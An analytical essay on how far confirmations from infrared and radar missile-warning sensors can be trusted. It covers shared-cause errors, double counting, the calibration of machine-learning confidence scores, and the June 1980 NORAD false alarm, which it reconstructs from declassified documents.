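Suppose one suspicious event in a million is an attack, and each of two sensors confirms 99% of attacks and falsely confirms 1% of harmless events. Among a million events, one sensor would falsely confirm about 10,000, so an event it confirms has about a 0.01% chance of being an attack. If the sensors' errors are independent, both would falsely confirm only about 100 of the same events, so an event they both confirm has about a 1% chance of being an attack.

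Now suppose that a tenth of each sensor's false confirmations come from a cause that affects both. This is a common-cause failure, one fault or event that makes several supposedly independent sensors wrong together. With $f$ for the false-confirmation rate and $\beta$ for the shared fraction,

$$P(\text{both falsely confirm}) \approx \beta f + \big((1-\beta)f\big)^2 = 0.001 + 0.000081 \approx 0.0011.$$

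The joint false rate is about eleven times as high as before, and the chance of an attack falls to 0.09%. The table adds a third sensor and a crisis in which one suspicious event in 1,000 is an attack. In the table's last row, the shared cause affects all three sensors.

| Confirmed by | False confirmations per million harmless events | Chance of attack, normal times | Chance of attack, crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
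| One sensor | 10,000 | 0.01% | 9% |
| Two, independent | 100 | 1% | 91% |
| Two, a tenth of errors shared | 1,081 | 0.09% | 48% |
| Three, independent | 1 | 49% | 99.9% |
| Three, a tenth of errors shared | 1,001 | 0.1% | 49% |

A third sensor adds almost nothing when false confirmations can share a cause, though it would be extremely valuable if the sensors were independent. Halving each sensor's false-confirmation rate would also help only modestly, raising the 0.09% to about 0.19%, whereas cutting the shared fraction from 10% to 1% would raise it to about 0.5%.

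These percentages are not estimates for any real system. A radar that has to find an object on the predicted path at the predicted time should falsely confirm far fewer than 1% of events. The prior is also a guess. If satellites had recorded 5,000 suspicious events a year for 50 years, none of them an attack, the true rate could still be as high as about one attack per 80,000 events, at 95% confidence. At that rate, two independent confirmations would put the probability of a real attack at about 11%.

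A large attack would produce many tracks, but many tracks are stronger evidence than one only if each could be wrong independently of the others. In November 1979, NORAD's display showed more than 200 missiles, all from the same test scenario.

### What a crisis changes

The crisis column shows that the same two confirmations can mean a 1% chance of attack in one week and a 91% chance in another, even though the sensors have not improved. Officers are right to take the political situation into account, since an attack is more likely in a crisis. But a suitable prior is hard to choose, and it is easy to set it too high.

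Harmless events also become more common. According to Hayes, a quiet shift at Buckley, the Colorado base that operates the warning satellites, involves six to 20 missiles, while combatants in wars such as those in Ukraine and Iran may fire hundreds in a day. If the daily chance of an attack rose a thousandfold while suspicious events rose twentyfold, the prior probability that any given event was an attack would rise only fiftyfold. Two independent confirmations would then raise that probability to about 33%, rather than 91%. Many of the extra events would be real missiles aimed at somebody else. Infrared and radar would both correctly detect them, so agreement between the sensors would establish that a missile was flying, but not that it was part of an attack on the United States.

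The error rates can also change. According to the 2011 instruction, operators of the theater warning system must take two separate actions to release a missile message in peacetime, which guards against accidental release. In a crisis or war, a site commander may reduce this to one. Peacetime false-report rates may therefore be too low for the period when they matter most.

An officer could also count the crisis twice. The software that the Defense Innovation Unit wants would fuse sensor data with classified intelligence reports, so its confidence score might already reflect an enemy's mobilisation. Suppose the software has raised the odds of an attack a thousandfold because of the mobilisation, and the officer, not knowing this, raises them a thousandfold again. After one sensor's confirmation, the chance of an attack would then appear to be 99% instead of 9%.

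### Where hidden dependence comes from

Sensors with different physics can share a good deal after the point of measurement.

| What the channels share | How they can go wrong together |
|---|---|
| Software | A defective update to a common program mislabels tracks from both |
| Training data | Two classifiers learn from the same simulated launches and misjudge the same real event |
| Communication links | A faulty relay or message processor corrupts both reports |
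| Clock | A wrong time signal shifts both tracks by the same amount, so they match in the wrong place |
| Cueing | An infrared alert tells the radar where to look, and the radar accepts a weaker echo there |
| The data themselves | One detection arrives by two routes and looks like two |

Cueing lets a radar find a faint target sooner but makes its confirmation weaker evidence of an attack. If the radar lowers its threshold in the cued area and its false-confirmation rate rises from 1% to 10%, its agreement multiplies the odds of an attack by about 10 instead of 99. With the normal-times prior, the probability of an attack after both confirmations would be 0.1% instead of 1%. Anyone interpreting the agreement needs to know the radar's false-confirmation rate for cued searches.

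Training data can create a subtler link between sensors. Real launches are scarce, and a developer might label old radar tracks by checking which ones the infrared system identified as missiles. The radar classifier would then learn to reproduce the infrared system's mistakes, even though it never receives an infrared image.

Hayes notes that the same satellites and ground stations supply both the strategic and the theater warning networks in the US. An officer who receives a warning from both networks may therefore have two reports of one infrared detection.

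A military could look in its own records for common causes of sensor error. With 5,000 harmless events a year and the illustrative error rates, sensors with independent errors would agree on a false alarm about once every two years. If they shared a tenth of their errors, they would do so about five times a year. The records would reveal frequent common causes, but not one that occurs once in 20 years.

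### What two billion phones can agree on

Google's Android earthquake alerts show the same effect in a system with a very large number of sensors. Every Android phone contains an accelerometer, the motion sensor used to rotate the screen. *Android Earthquake Alerts* (Stogaitis, 2025) explains that when a stationary phone detects what may be an earthquake's first wave, it sends a signal and a rough location to Google's server. The server checks many phones before it issues an alert, because phones also shake for other reasons.

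Requiring sensors to agree almost eliminates false alerts from independent errors. Suppose 100 phones in an area each have a 1% chance of shaking independently in a given few seconds, and the server requires at least 20 to shake together before it sends an alert. The chance of this happening by coincidence is less than one in a billion billion. Nearly all the remaining false alerts must come from something that shakes many phones at once.

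Of 1,279 earthquake alerts up to March 2024, three were false, according to Live Science's *Google has turned 2 billion smartphones into a global earthquake warning system*. Thunderstorms triggered two of them. The third came from an unrelated mass notification that made a number of phones vibrate, so the phones' readings agreed because of their own vibration rather than any movement of the ground.

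The Live Science article describes a paper in *Science* by Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues (2025), *Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones*. The article's details call for some caution because it gets another of the paper's findings backwards. The paper found that 85% of people who received an alert felt shaking, but the article says that 85% of people who experienced an earthquake received an alert.

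Three false alerts in 1,279 is a very good record, but largely because earthquakes are frequent. The system made about one false alert a year. If it made false alerts at that yearly rate while monitoring for an event that occurs once a century, about 99% of its alerts would be false.

A separate sensor network can expose an error that adding more phones would not. On 14 February 2025, Android phones in São Paulo and Rio de Janeiro received two alerts for earthquakes off the Brazilian coast. Agência Brasil's *National Observatory sees no sign of earthquake announced by Google* (2025) reported that the Brazilian Seismographic Network had detected nothing there. Seismometers measure ground motion, as phones do, so this was not dual phenomenology. The seismometers' evidence was still valuable because they share neither hardware nor software with the phones.

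Sometimes a separate set of seismometers would agree on the wrong answer. On 26 October 2024, Israel's earthquake-warning system detected real shaking from a planned military explosion, but classified it as a magnitude 5.2 earthquake and alerted more than a million people, according to Yagoda-Biran, Nof and Zwebner in *Monitoring public reaction to an unnecessary earthquake early warning alert*. Similarly, in missile warning, infrared and radar can both correctly detect a space launch while an officer or a classifier misjudges its purpose.

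### Counting the same evidence twice

Double counting happens when a system treats repeated or overlapping evidence as independent. In the illustrative numbers, one sensor's confirmation multiplies the odds of an attack by 99. If the same confirmation arrives twice and the software counts both copies, it multiplies the odds by 99 × 99 and calculates a 1% chance of an attack instead of 0.01%.

The US network deliberately duplicates warning messages, sending them by a fast route and by a slower one built to survive an attack, so that at least one copy arrives. Software at the receiving end deletes the extra copy. Operators can also create duplicates by accident. The instruction requires a site that reports one missile under two track numbers, a "double release", to cancel one of them immediately.

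Exact copies are easy to remove, but a processed copy may be hard to recognize. If site A sends its track to site B, which merges it with its own data and sends the result back, A receives its own evidence back in a different form. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) lists this as a common source of overconfidence, along with sensors that share noise or rely on the same map or prior.

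*Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) gives a minimal example with two estimates, each with a variance of 1. The usual formula for independent estimates gives a fused variance of 0.5, but if the two are copies of one estimate, the real variance is still 1. Ten copies would reduce the reported variance to 0.1 without adding any information.

Covariance intersection is a fusion rule for cases in which nobody knows how far the errors overlap. For two estimates $x_A$ and $x_B$ with variances $P_A$ and $P_B$, it chooses a weight $\omega$ between 0 and 1 and computes

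$$\frac{1}{P} = \frac{\omega}{P_A} + \frac{1-\omega}{P_B}, \qquad \hat{x} = P\left(\frac{\omega\,x_A}{P_A} + \frac{(1-\omega)\,x_B}{P_B}\right).$$

The weights add up to 1, so the rule never gives the evidence more weight than one full estimate. Two estimates with a variance of 1 give a fused variance of 1, whether or not one is a copy of the other.

The guarantee has a short proof. Let $e_A$ and $e_B$ be the errors of the two estimates and $e$ that of the fused one. The square of a weighted average is never larger than the weighted average of the squares, so

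$$\frac{E[e^2]}{P^2} = E\left[\left(\omega\frac{e_A}{P_A} + (1-\omega)\frac{e_B}{P_B}\right)^2\right] \le \omega\frac{E[e_A^2]}{P_A^2} + (1-\omega)\frac{E[e_B^2]}{P_B^2} \le \frac{1}{P}.$$

Multiplying by $P^2$ gives $E[e^2] \le P$. The argument does not depend on the correlation between the errors. The last step does require that neither input understates its own uncertainty, as *Collaborative Bearing Estimation Using Set Membership Methods* (2023) states. The radar with the hidden 3 km bias violates this condition, so covariance intersection protects against double counting but not against that bias.

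For a single quantity such as altitude, covariance intersection does no better than keeping the more precise estimate. It is more useful when sensors have different strengths. Suppose the satellites locate a missile to within 1 km in one direction and 4 km in another, and the radar does the reverse. Combining the estimates as if their errors were independent gives about 0.97 km in both directions. Covariance intersection with equal weights gives about 1.37 km, still far better than the 4 km each sensor achieves in its weaker direction.

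That caution can be excessive. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Robust Fusion and Kalman Filtering Under Unknown Correlations* (2016) called the rule's error bound very conservative in a numerical example, and proposed fusing for the worst possible correlation instead. Designers often know something about the overlap, and a variant called split covariance intersection uses that knowledge. If at most a tenth of each variance in the minimal example could come from shared error, the variant would give a fused variance of 0.55 instead of 1. Ajgl and Straka (2024), in *Dual Approach to Inverse Covariance Intersection Fusion*, describe research on wholly unknown correlation as mature and research on partly known correlation as active.

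For yes-or-no confirmations, two sensors cannot both be wrong more often than either one is, so the joint false rate is at most 1% in the illustrative numbers. If we don't know how the sensors' errors are related, their agreement might be no stronger evidence than a single confirmation.

### The argument over fused verdicts

An officer can discount agreement that may have a shared cause only if the system shows what each sensor detected. Richter and Tom argue that sensor fusion can remove this information. A fusion model that multiplies the evidence from each modality will report the same confidence whether infrared and radar each favour a missile by 99 to one, or infrared favours it by 9,801 to one and radar contributes nothing. In the second case, a single faulty infrared chain could have produced the entire result.

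Richter and Tom write about China, which now has both infrared warning satellites and large warning radars, and so could apply dual phenomenology. They cite several papers on merging sensor data to recognise ballistic missiles faster, all by authors linked to the Chinese military, including one from a missile test complex in Xinjiang. They also cite a 2018 review of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI, whose authors worried mainly about misses, unlike US military analysts. Richter and Tom fear that officers with only minutes to decide might rely on a high-confidence fused result instead of waiting for two separate systems to agree.

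Fusion has substantial advantages. It can reduce the effect of noise or errors in any one sensor, keep a system working when a sensor fails, and shorten detection time. CSIS's *Sensors and Command and Control* adds that trade-offs in frequency and power can limit a radar to either tracking objects or telling them apart, so a defence needs data from several. A strict two-sensor rule also misses more attacks. In the illustrative numbers, requiring both confirmations misses 2% of attacks, while accepting either one misses only 0.01% but falsely confirms 2% of harmless events. A fused model can balance missed attacks against false confirmations more finely than either rule.

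A system could keep both these benefits and the safeguard by using the fused track to raise the alert and separate infrared and radar assessments to confirm it before anyone decides whether to retaliate. According to Richter and Tom, signs that China has kept the safeguard would include such separate assessments, evidence that fused outputs are only advisory, and more discussion of false alarms among political leaders. They find few of these signs in Chinese military journals and conclude that China likely lacks dual phenomenology safeguards.

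That conclusion goes further than their evidence. They say that research on fusion doesn't necessarily mean China has no such requirement, and that the system's secrecy makes a high-confidence judgement difficult. Engineers publish algorithms in journals, but a rule about who must confirm an attack would probably be secret in any country, so its absence from the journals is weak evidence. Chinese writers have also discussed the danger openly. One, writing in the military's own newspaper, used false alarms from 1980 and 1983 to argue against automated retaliation.

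Separate assessments of infrared and radar data would be good evidence that officers can see which type of sensor detected an object, but weaker evidence that the detections are independent. An inspector who found separate algorithms for infrared and radar would still need to know whether developers had trained both on the same simulated launches, and whether an infrared alert had lowered the radar's detection threshold.

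## What does a confidence score on an alert mean?

In September 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit asked for software that would attach a confidence score to each alert. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) reports that contractors should show "significant speed and accuracy improvements" over existing systems. But a fast, accurate system can still produce misleading scores, because accuracy measures how often its answers are right, not whether the wrong ones get lower scores.

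### Four readings of "94%"

If a screen shows "missile, 94%", the number is most likely the model's score, which is the largest output of a formula that converts the network's raw scores into numbers that add up to one. These outputs would look like probabilities even if the network's weights were random.

An officer will probably read the number as the chance that a missile is really there. That chance depends on how common missiles are among the tracks the system examines. Suppose the developers trained the model on equal numbers of missiles and false tracks, but in use there are 1,200 false tracks for every launch, the ratio reported for SBIRS. If the score was right for the training mix, and missiles and false tracks each look the same in use as in training, then

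$$\text{odds in use} = \frac{0.94}{0.06} \times \frac{1/1200}{1} \approx 0.013,$$

or a chance of about 1.3%. Developers can build this correction into the score, but the officer can't tell from the screen whether they did.

Data quality is separate from confidence, although the officer might also take 94% as a sign that the sensors were working well. A faulty sensor can produce a high score, and an ambiguous object should get a middling score even when the recording is perfect.

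Finally, a confidence score doesn't show whether the model was trained on similar events. A network trained on launches from silos could give 94% to the first launch it processes from a new type of submarine. Wang and Qin point out that detecting unfamiliar inputs and calibrating confidence are separate aims, and that a confidence score alone doesn't show whether a system should drop a doubtful sensor or repair its data.

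### Measuring calibration

A score is calibrated if alerts with a given score turn out to be real that often:

$$P(\text{real} \mid \text{score} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p.$$

An evaluator can check this by sorting past alerts into bands by score and comparing the average score in each band with the share of its alerts that were real events. The table shows this comparison for 1,000 invented alerts.

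| Score | Alerts | Average score | Real events | Share real | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 200 | 60% | 130 | 65% | 5 points |
| 70–80% | 200 | 75% | 140 | 70% | 5 points |
| 80–90% | 200 | 85% | 150 | 75% | 10 points |
| 90–100% | 400 | 95% | 320 | 80% | 15 points |

The expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps, weighting each band $b$ by its share of the alerts:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \text{share real}_b - \text{average score}_b \rvert = 0.2(0.05) + 0.2(0.05) + 0.2(0.10) + 0.4(0.15) = 0.10.$$

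The scores are off by 10 percentage points on average. The top band is the most worrying for a warning crew because one in five of its alerts was false, compared with the one in twenty expected from the scores.

A low calibration error doesn't make a score useful. Since 740 of the 1,000 alerts were real, a program that put "74%" on every alert would have a calibration error of zero, but its scores wouldn't help separate real alerts from false ones. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for real, 0 for false). Lower is better, and both miscalibration and failure to separate real alerts from false ones raise it. If every alert carries its band's average score, the model in the table gets 0.201, which is worse than the 0.192 for a constant 74%. With each band's score corrected to the share of its alerts that were real, the model gets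 0.189. The model had some ability to sort alerts, but its overconfidence outweighed that benefit.

### Why good test results may not carry over

Calibration is an average over all alerts with the same score, so it can hide a badly calibrated group. Suppose a system gives 1,000 alerts a confidence score of 90%. Of these, 900 come from healthy sensors and 95% of them are real, while 100 come from a degraded sensor and only 45% are real. In total 900 alerts are real, so the score is perfectly calibrated, even though most alerts from the degraded sensor are false. If a crisis or an attack on the sensors raised the share of alerts from degraded sensors from a tenth to a half, only 70% of alerts scored at 90% would be real.

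This is one form of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. In 2019 Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues compared many methods for estimating a model's uncertainty on increasingly corrupted images and other shifted data. They found that calibration generally worsened as the shift grew, and that good calibration on the original test data did not predict good calibration on the shifted data.

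Rare events have very little effect on the average. Suppose a system scores 100,000 tracks a year, and its scores are perfectly calibrated except for ten false tracks from a fault nobody anticipated, each of which it marks 94%. Those ten tracks raise the calibration error by only

$$\frac{10}{100{,}000} \times 0.94 \approx 0.0001.$$

An evaluator could check rare events separately, but would have few cases to work with, and none for nuclear missile attacks. If an evaluator had ten alerts marked 90% and nine were real, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from about 56% to 99.7%.

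### Five methods and one biased radar

Machine-learning researchers have developed several ways to make a score more honest or to report uncertainty beside it. A deliberately simple classifier shows how each copes with a faulty sensor. Let $z_I$ and $z_R$ be infrared and radar readings, rescaled to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, and let the probability of a missile be

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_I + z_R)}}.$$

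If both readings are zero, the evidence is balanced and $p$ is 50%. If the radar drops out and the software substitutes its average, $p$ stays at 50%. But if a fault adds three standard deviations to the radar reading, $p$ rises to 95%.

Temperature scaling divides a network's raw scores by a number $T$ before converting them to probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{a_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{a_j/T}}.$$

Developers choose the $T$ that best fits a set of labelled examples kept out of training. With two categories, a $T$ of 2 turns a score of 94% into 80%. The ranking of the categories doesn't change, so this corrects overconfidence without affecting accuracy. The same $T$ applies to every alert, so it isn't guaranteed to correct the score on any particular one. The method also assumes that the model will be as overconfident in use as it was on the labelled examples. With a $T$ of 2, the biased radar still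 produces a score of 82%, although the healthy readings supported 50%.

An ensemble trains several networks from different starting points and averages their probabilities. The spread (variance) of those probabilities is a measure of uncertainty. Wang and Qin derive an identity for their own mixture of predictions that also explains why averaging helps: the squared error of the average equals the average squared error minus the spread. Because the spread can't be negative, an ensemble's squared error is never larger than the average squared error of its members. For example, if two networks give a real missile probabilities of 90% and 50%, their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.13. The spread is 0.04, so the combined prediction of 70% has a squared error of 0.09.

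The spread in the networks' answers is a good warning only if the networks go wrong in different ways, but they all receive the same biased reading. If five versions of the simple classifier multiplied the radar reading by weights between 0.8 and 1.2, their answers would range from 92% to 97%, and an officer would see close agreement.

Evidential networks, which conflict discounting uses, report an amount of evidence, so a single network can in principle distinguish balanced evidence from a lack of it. But training examples are labelled only with categories such as "missile" or "satellite", not with how much evidence the network should report. Viktor Bengs, Eyke Hüllermeier and Willem Waegeman argued in 2022 that minimising error on such labels doesn't reward accurate reporting of uncertainty caused by a lack of evidence. A bias that resembles a strong radar echo can therefore increase the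 reported evidence and lower the reported uncertainty.

Out-of-distribution scores measure how unusual an input is. A common one is the distance between an input's features $z$ and the training average $\mu$, adjusted for the normal spread $\Sigma$:

$$d^2 = (z - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu).$$

Developers can set a threshold so that a known share of healthy inputs exceeds it, but this doesn't determine how many faulty inputs will. In the simple classifier, if healthy readings are independent and normally distributed, 1% of them have a $d^2$ above 9.21. With the biased radar, $d^2$ is exactly 9, so the input passes. A stricter threshold of 5.99 would catch it but would also flag 5% of healthy inputs. No such threshold would catch a replay, because its readings are as ordinary as the originals. A high $d^2$ is also not evidence against an attack, since a real mass attack would be unlike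 anything in the training data.

Conformal prediction outputs a set of possible categories instead of one probability. It takes $n$ labelled examples and records $s_i = 1 - p_{\text{true}}$ for each, so $s_i$ is large when the model gave the correct category a low probability. To include the correct category at least 90% of the time, it finds the value $q$ in position $\lceil 0.9(n+1) \rceil$ when the $s_i$ are sorted from smallest to largest, and then outputs every category with

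$$p_k \ge 1 - q.$$

With 99 examples, $q$ is the 90th value. If that value is 0.8, the method keeps every category with a probability of at least 20%. Applied to the simple classifier, the method would output "missile or not a missile" for the balanced evidence, correctly showing that the evidence does not settle which it is.

Conformal prediction has the strongest guarantee of the five methods, since it holds for any model, however poor, and any number of examples. But it requires the new case to be exchangeable with the earlier ones, as if all had come from the same pool in random order. A radar that developed its bias after calibration breaks this condition. The method would then output "missile" alone, because the alternative has a probability of only 5%.

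The 90% is also an average over all cases. With one launch for every 1,200 false tracks, a system could leave "missile" out of the set for every real launch and still satisfy the guarantee. Developers can calibrate each category separately, but covering 99% of launches this way takes at least 99 recorded launches. For nuclear attacks, with no recorded cases, a system could keep the guarantee only by listing "attack" as a possibility every time.

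### Does confidence fall when a sensor fails?

If a model is calibrated both with and without a certain sensor, removing that sensor can't raise its average confidence. Extra evidence can strengthen or weaken a conclusion, but on average it raises the highest probability or leaves it the same. Confidence in an individual alert can still rise for good reason when a sensor is removed. If the odds of a missile start even, infrared data favour a missile by 99 to one, and data from a working radar count against it by ten to one, the combined probability of a missile is 91%, compared with 99% without the radar.

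In 2023 Huan Ma and colleagues found that the confidence of multimodal classifiers could increase when some modalities were corrupted. They proposed penalising a model during training whenever removing a modality raised its confidence. The penalty is reasonable on average but too strict for an alert where the removed sensor's reading conflicted with the others.

More recent results are mixed. Conflict discounting separated contradictory samples from clean ones perfectly on one dataset but did little better than chance on two others, and Palo and colleagues' learned reliability weights failed under severe degradation. Suttorp and colleagues' drone detector often reported drones in empty frames, yet in the cases where it could have withheld a detection, its uncertainty never exceeded 0.046 on a scale from 0 to 1. A threshold low enough to have any effect would have had to separate right from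 wrong detections within that narrow range.

The driving benchmarks can't show whether a model becomes less confident when its inputs are corrupted, because average precision depends only on how the model ranks its detections. Halving every confidence score would leave the result unchanged. A detector that loses 51 points of average precision in snow might be much less confident there, or just as confident as before.

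Wang and Qin measure a kind of calibration, but for predictions of how much dropping a sensor would reduce the error. They compare their method, which learns from the actual errors, with a rule that favours dropping a sensor if the network's output becomes more certain without it. In the simple classifier, this rule would keep the biased radar, because the output is 95% with it and 50% without it.

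These experiments show that a designer can't assume confidence will drop when a sensor fails, but they don't measure how often it doesn't drop in missile warning.

### What US warning crews report

American warning crews have long expressed confidence in words. The fullest public account of the current practice is unofficial and comes from Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer and co-founder of the disarmament group Global Zero. According to Blair (2019), in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, warning teams must report within four minutes of a launch whether they have no, medium or high confidence that North America faces a nuclear missile threat. If confidence is medium or high, officials notify the president. The head of Strategic Command gives a briefing on the threat and the response options at about minute nine, and the president has until about minute 17 to decide.

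On Blair's timeline, the first confidence report comes at minute four, and the ground radars detect the missiles at least six minutes later, between minutes 10 and 15. The briefing may also be over by then. Space Operations Command's directive *Space Warning Squadrons* (2022) states that the infrared satellites' outputs "cannot, by themselves, provide unambiguous strategic warning". If both documents are right, "high confidence" at minute four would have to rest on the infrared data, perhaps with the number of missiles and the political situation, and not on confirmation by two kinds of sensor. The precise criteria are not public.

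Blair's scale also has no "low" rating. "No confidence" could mean that the crew has good evidence against an attack or that it lacks the evidence to judge, and the two cases call for different actions.

Operators once reported confidence for individual sensors too. *Defensive Watch* (1985), in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes PAVE PAWS radar operators passing on their confidence that a report was valid, along with the type of object, the launch time and the predicted impact. According to the article, no significant action followed until a source other than the satellites had verified the sighting, unless there was early and substantial evidence from one source. An operator's confidence in one radar's report is easier to interpret than a rating for the whole threat, because it is clear what evidence it covers.

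By contrast, the visible categories in the redacted 2011 Strategic Command instruction that Hayes analyses describe the type of event and the state of the equipment. The text distinguishes missile threats from non-threat events and refers to events that commanders have "assessed as YES", but Hayes quotes no scale of confidence from it. Infrared or radar coverage that falls short of green is rated yellow, or red if it covers less than 25% of the threat area. In the theater network, each station reports the worst status among its sensors, processors and communications. A satellite view is rated green only if two satellites cover the whole area of interest from different angles.

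These colours rate data quality, with the advantage that one good component can't hide a bad one. They describe what the network could detect in general, so a green rating doesn't mean a particular alert is sound. Hayes also criticises the instruction for demanding "unambiguous" warning throughout, which he thinks is likely to mislead. According to the instruction itself, operators can adjust the rate of anomalous reports but never eliminate them.

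U.S. Strategic Command's *Theater Event Systems (TES) Architecture and Operations* (2004) sets out a format for spoken theater warning reports. A station announces whether there was one launch or several, the country of origin, the direction of flight, the areas at risk and the earliest time of impact. The format has no field for confidence. Other stations then say they agree, give only the details on which they differ, or say they have nothing to report. The warning center summarizes the reports and may discount information it knows to be invalid.

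This procedure lets listeners hear where the stations disagree, which a fused percentage would not show. But listeners can't tell from "nothing to report" whether a station should have detected the launch or couldn't have. Under the 2011 instruction, the center must also give theater users a "worst case" scenario. This is sensible for troops who need to take cover, as long as nobody higher in the chain of command mistakes the worst case for the most likely one.

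### How readers interpret words and numbers

People disagree widely about what probability words mean. In 1951 a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible for it, later asked colleagues who had approved the phrase what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

Since 2015 a US intelligence directive has tied words for likelihood to ranges of probability, such as 55–80% for "likely" and 80–95% for "very likely". The phrase "high confidence of attack" mixes confidence, which concerns the basis for a judgement, with likelihood, which concerns the event. Because of this difference, the directive also forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

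People can misread a probability phrase even when its definition is printed elsewhere. In a study of people in 24 countries, David Budescu and colleagues reported in 2014 that readers took the UN climate panel's probability phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. Readers came closer to the intended meaning when the number range appeared beside the phrase.

Numbers can also be misunderstood, because readers may not know what a percentage refers to. Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues asked people in five cities in 2005 what "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" meant. New York was the only city where a majority chose the standard meaning, that it rains on three out of ten days with such a forecast. Others thought it would rain 30% of the time or over 30% of the area. These studies mostly involved members of the public, and a trained crew should do better with a scale it uses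 every day. But training can't help if the designers never specified what the 94% refers to.

### One alert in two versions

Suppose a missile rises at 04:02 and a satellite detects it a minute later. The crew has to report at 04:06. A system with a single score might display:

"04:06 – Missile threat to North America – 94%"

A fuller report of the same event could look like this. All the details are invented.

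| Item | Report at 04:06 |
|---|---|
| Assessment | Missile: likely, about 70%. Attack on North America: cannot assess before 04:14 |
| Infrared | Satellite A: rising heat source in every image since 04:03. Satellite B: out of service since 03:51, so the position is uncertain |
| Radar | No detection. The object should still be below the horizon, so this is not evidence against a missile. Expected in view at 04:14 |
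| Data quality | Satellite A passed its last calibration check at 02:00. A relay clock was 0.4 seconds slow; software has corrected the times |
| Provenance | Live data, signed on board satellite A. Two copies arrived by different routes; the system counted them once |
| Familiarity | Brightness and speed within the training range. No training launches from this location |
| Model score | 94%. Of 31 earlier alerts with a score above 90% and only one satellite, 22 were missiles |
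| Other explanations | Unannounced space launch; missile test; missile aimed elsewhere. A ground fire is unlikely because the source is rising |

The 70% comes from the record of comparable alerts, not from the model. The crew should treat it as a rough guide, because there are only 31 such alerts and none came from this location. With so few, the true share could be from about 52% to 86%. The report also separates whether the object is a missile from whether it is part of an attack on North America. One satellite can provide some evidence about the first question but can't yet settle the second.

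Crews shouldn't use "cannot assess" to avoid a difficult judgement, so the entry includes the time when the radar should be able to confirm or contradict the track, 04:14. On Blair's timeline the president would have until about 04:19 to decide, which leaves five minutes to use the radar result. A crew that may report only no, medium or high confidence at 04:06 can't use that scale to report that a radar check is due at 04:14.

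## Could operators check the alerts in past false alarms?

A detailed report like that one helps a crew only if somebody can test what it contains. An independent check of an alert has four requirements:

1. Evidence that did not pass through the system being checked, from a sensor that should have detected a real attack by then.
2. The skill to read that evidence without the system's help.
3. Enough time to read it before somebody has to act.
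4. The authority to act on the result, at least by holding back a response.

The check fails if any of these is missing. A radar feed doesn't help an officer who has to act before looking at it, and an officer who knows an alert is false still needs a way to stop the response. Enough is publicly known about two Cold War false alarms, one American and one Soviet, to show how far officers could meet these requirements.

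### 3 June 1980

In the early hours of 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command (SAC) falsely showed submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Pavel Podvig, a researcher on Russian nuclear forces, has reconstructed the events from declassified documents, and the timeline below follows his order. Most of the times come from *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980), a NORAD staff paper, and *False Missile Alert* (Defense Department, 1980), a memo that Defense Secretary Harold Brown sent to President Carter four days after the alert. The starting hour comes from Hart and Goldwater, because the NORAD paper gives 05:25, which matches neither Eastern nor Greenwich time.

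| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 02:25 | SAC's display shows 2 submarine-launched missiles and, 18 seconds later, 200 |
| 02:27 | SAC's duty controller orders bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 02:28 | NORAD reports no detection by any sensor |
| About 02:29 | SAC's display has cleared; crews shut down engines but stay on board |
| 02:31 | SAC's display shows 2,020 intercontinental missiles |
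| 02:37 | The Pentagon command center's display shows 200 submarine-launched missiles |
| 02:39 | The Pentagon's duty officer convenes a Missile Display Conference; soon afterwards the display shows 220 intercontinental missiles, all of which have already landed |
| 02:40 | NORAD assesses the data as false |
| 02:49 | The duty officer convenes a Threat Assessment Conference, the next level up |
| 02:51 | Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
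| 02:54 | NORAD formally reports that there is no attack |
| 02:57 | The conference ends |
| 02:58 | SAC ends its alert |

NORAD's main computer had not reported any missiles. The fault was in a smaller machine that packed the main computer's results into messages for the other command posts. This machine constantly sent test messages to show that the lines were working. They had the same format as an attack warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. A failing 46-cent chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with 2s, so 000 could become 002 and then 200. This is why the command posts received different numbers. No program checked the outgoing messages against the main computer's results.

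NORAD's own screens received their data by another route and never showed a false missile. According to Hart and Goldwater, SAC telephoned NORAD soon after the first missiles appeared, though no other account mentions this call. NORAD's officers could truthfully answer that they had no sign of a launch, but they had no display of what NORAD was sending, so they couldn't see what was on SAC's screen or tell why it was there.

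SAC's officers could check what NORAD told them, because they still had the direct sensor feeds that had exposed the false attack of November 1979. They had both satellite and radar feeds to check for the submarine-launched missiles. They had only satellite feeds to check for the 2,020 intercontinental missiles, but the satellites were very unlikely to have missed so many launches. According to the fact sheet that Carter read on 5 June, NORAD's data showed all the sensors working properly throughout, so the lack of detections was evidence that no missiles had been launched.

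Air Force personnel told the senators' staff that all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were false. They gave three reasons: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and different posts had different numbers. Only the sensors provided an independent check, since the other two signs appeared only because the fault was crude.

### Knowing and stopping

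According to *False Missile Alerts* (Brown, 1980), another memo to the president, officers recognised the false alarm within two or three minutes but took half an hour more to end it.

SAC's controller ordered the engine start before anyone had finished a check because his instructions required him to alert the bombers on any indication of attack. The bombers would have had only a few minutes to escape a real attack. Pacific Command's aircraft took off because the Threat Assessment Conference had begun, 11 minutes after NORAD had assessed the data as false. The aircraft stayed up for several hours, according to the National Security Archive.

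It is hard to explain why the duty officer convened that conference. Hart and Goldwater write that he did it to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this far too generous, since all the command posts already believed the data were false. He sees no good reason for either conference. He thinks the officers followed their checklists, which had no entry for a display that nobody trusted or understood.

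### 6 June and the missing explanation

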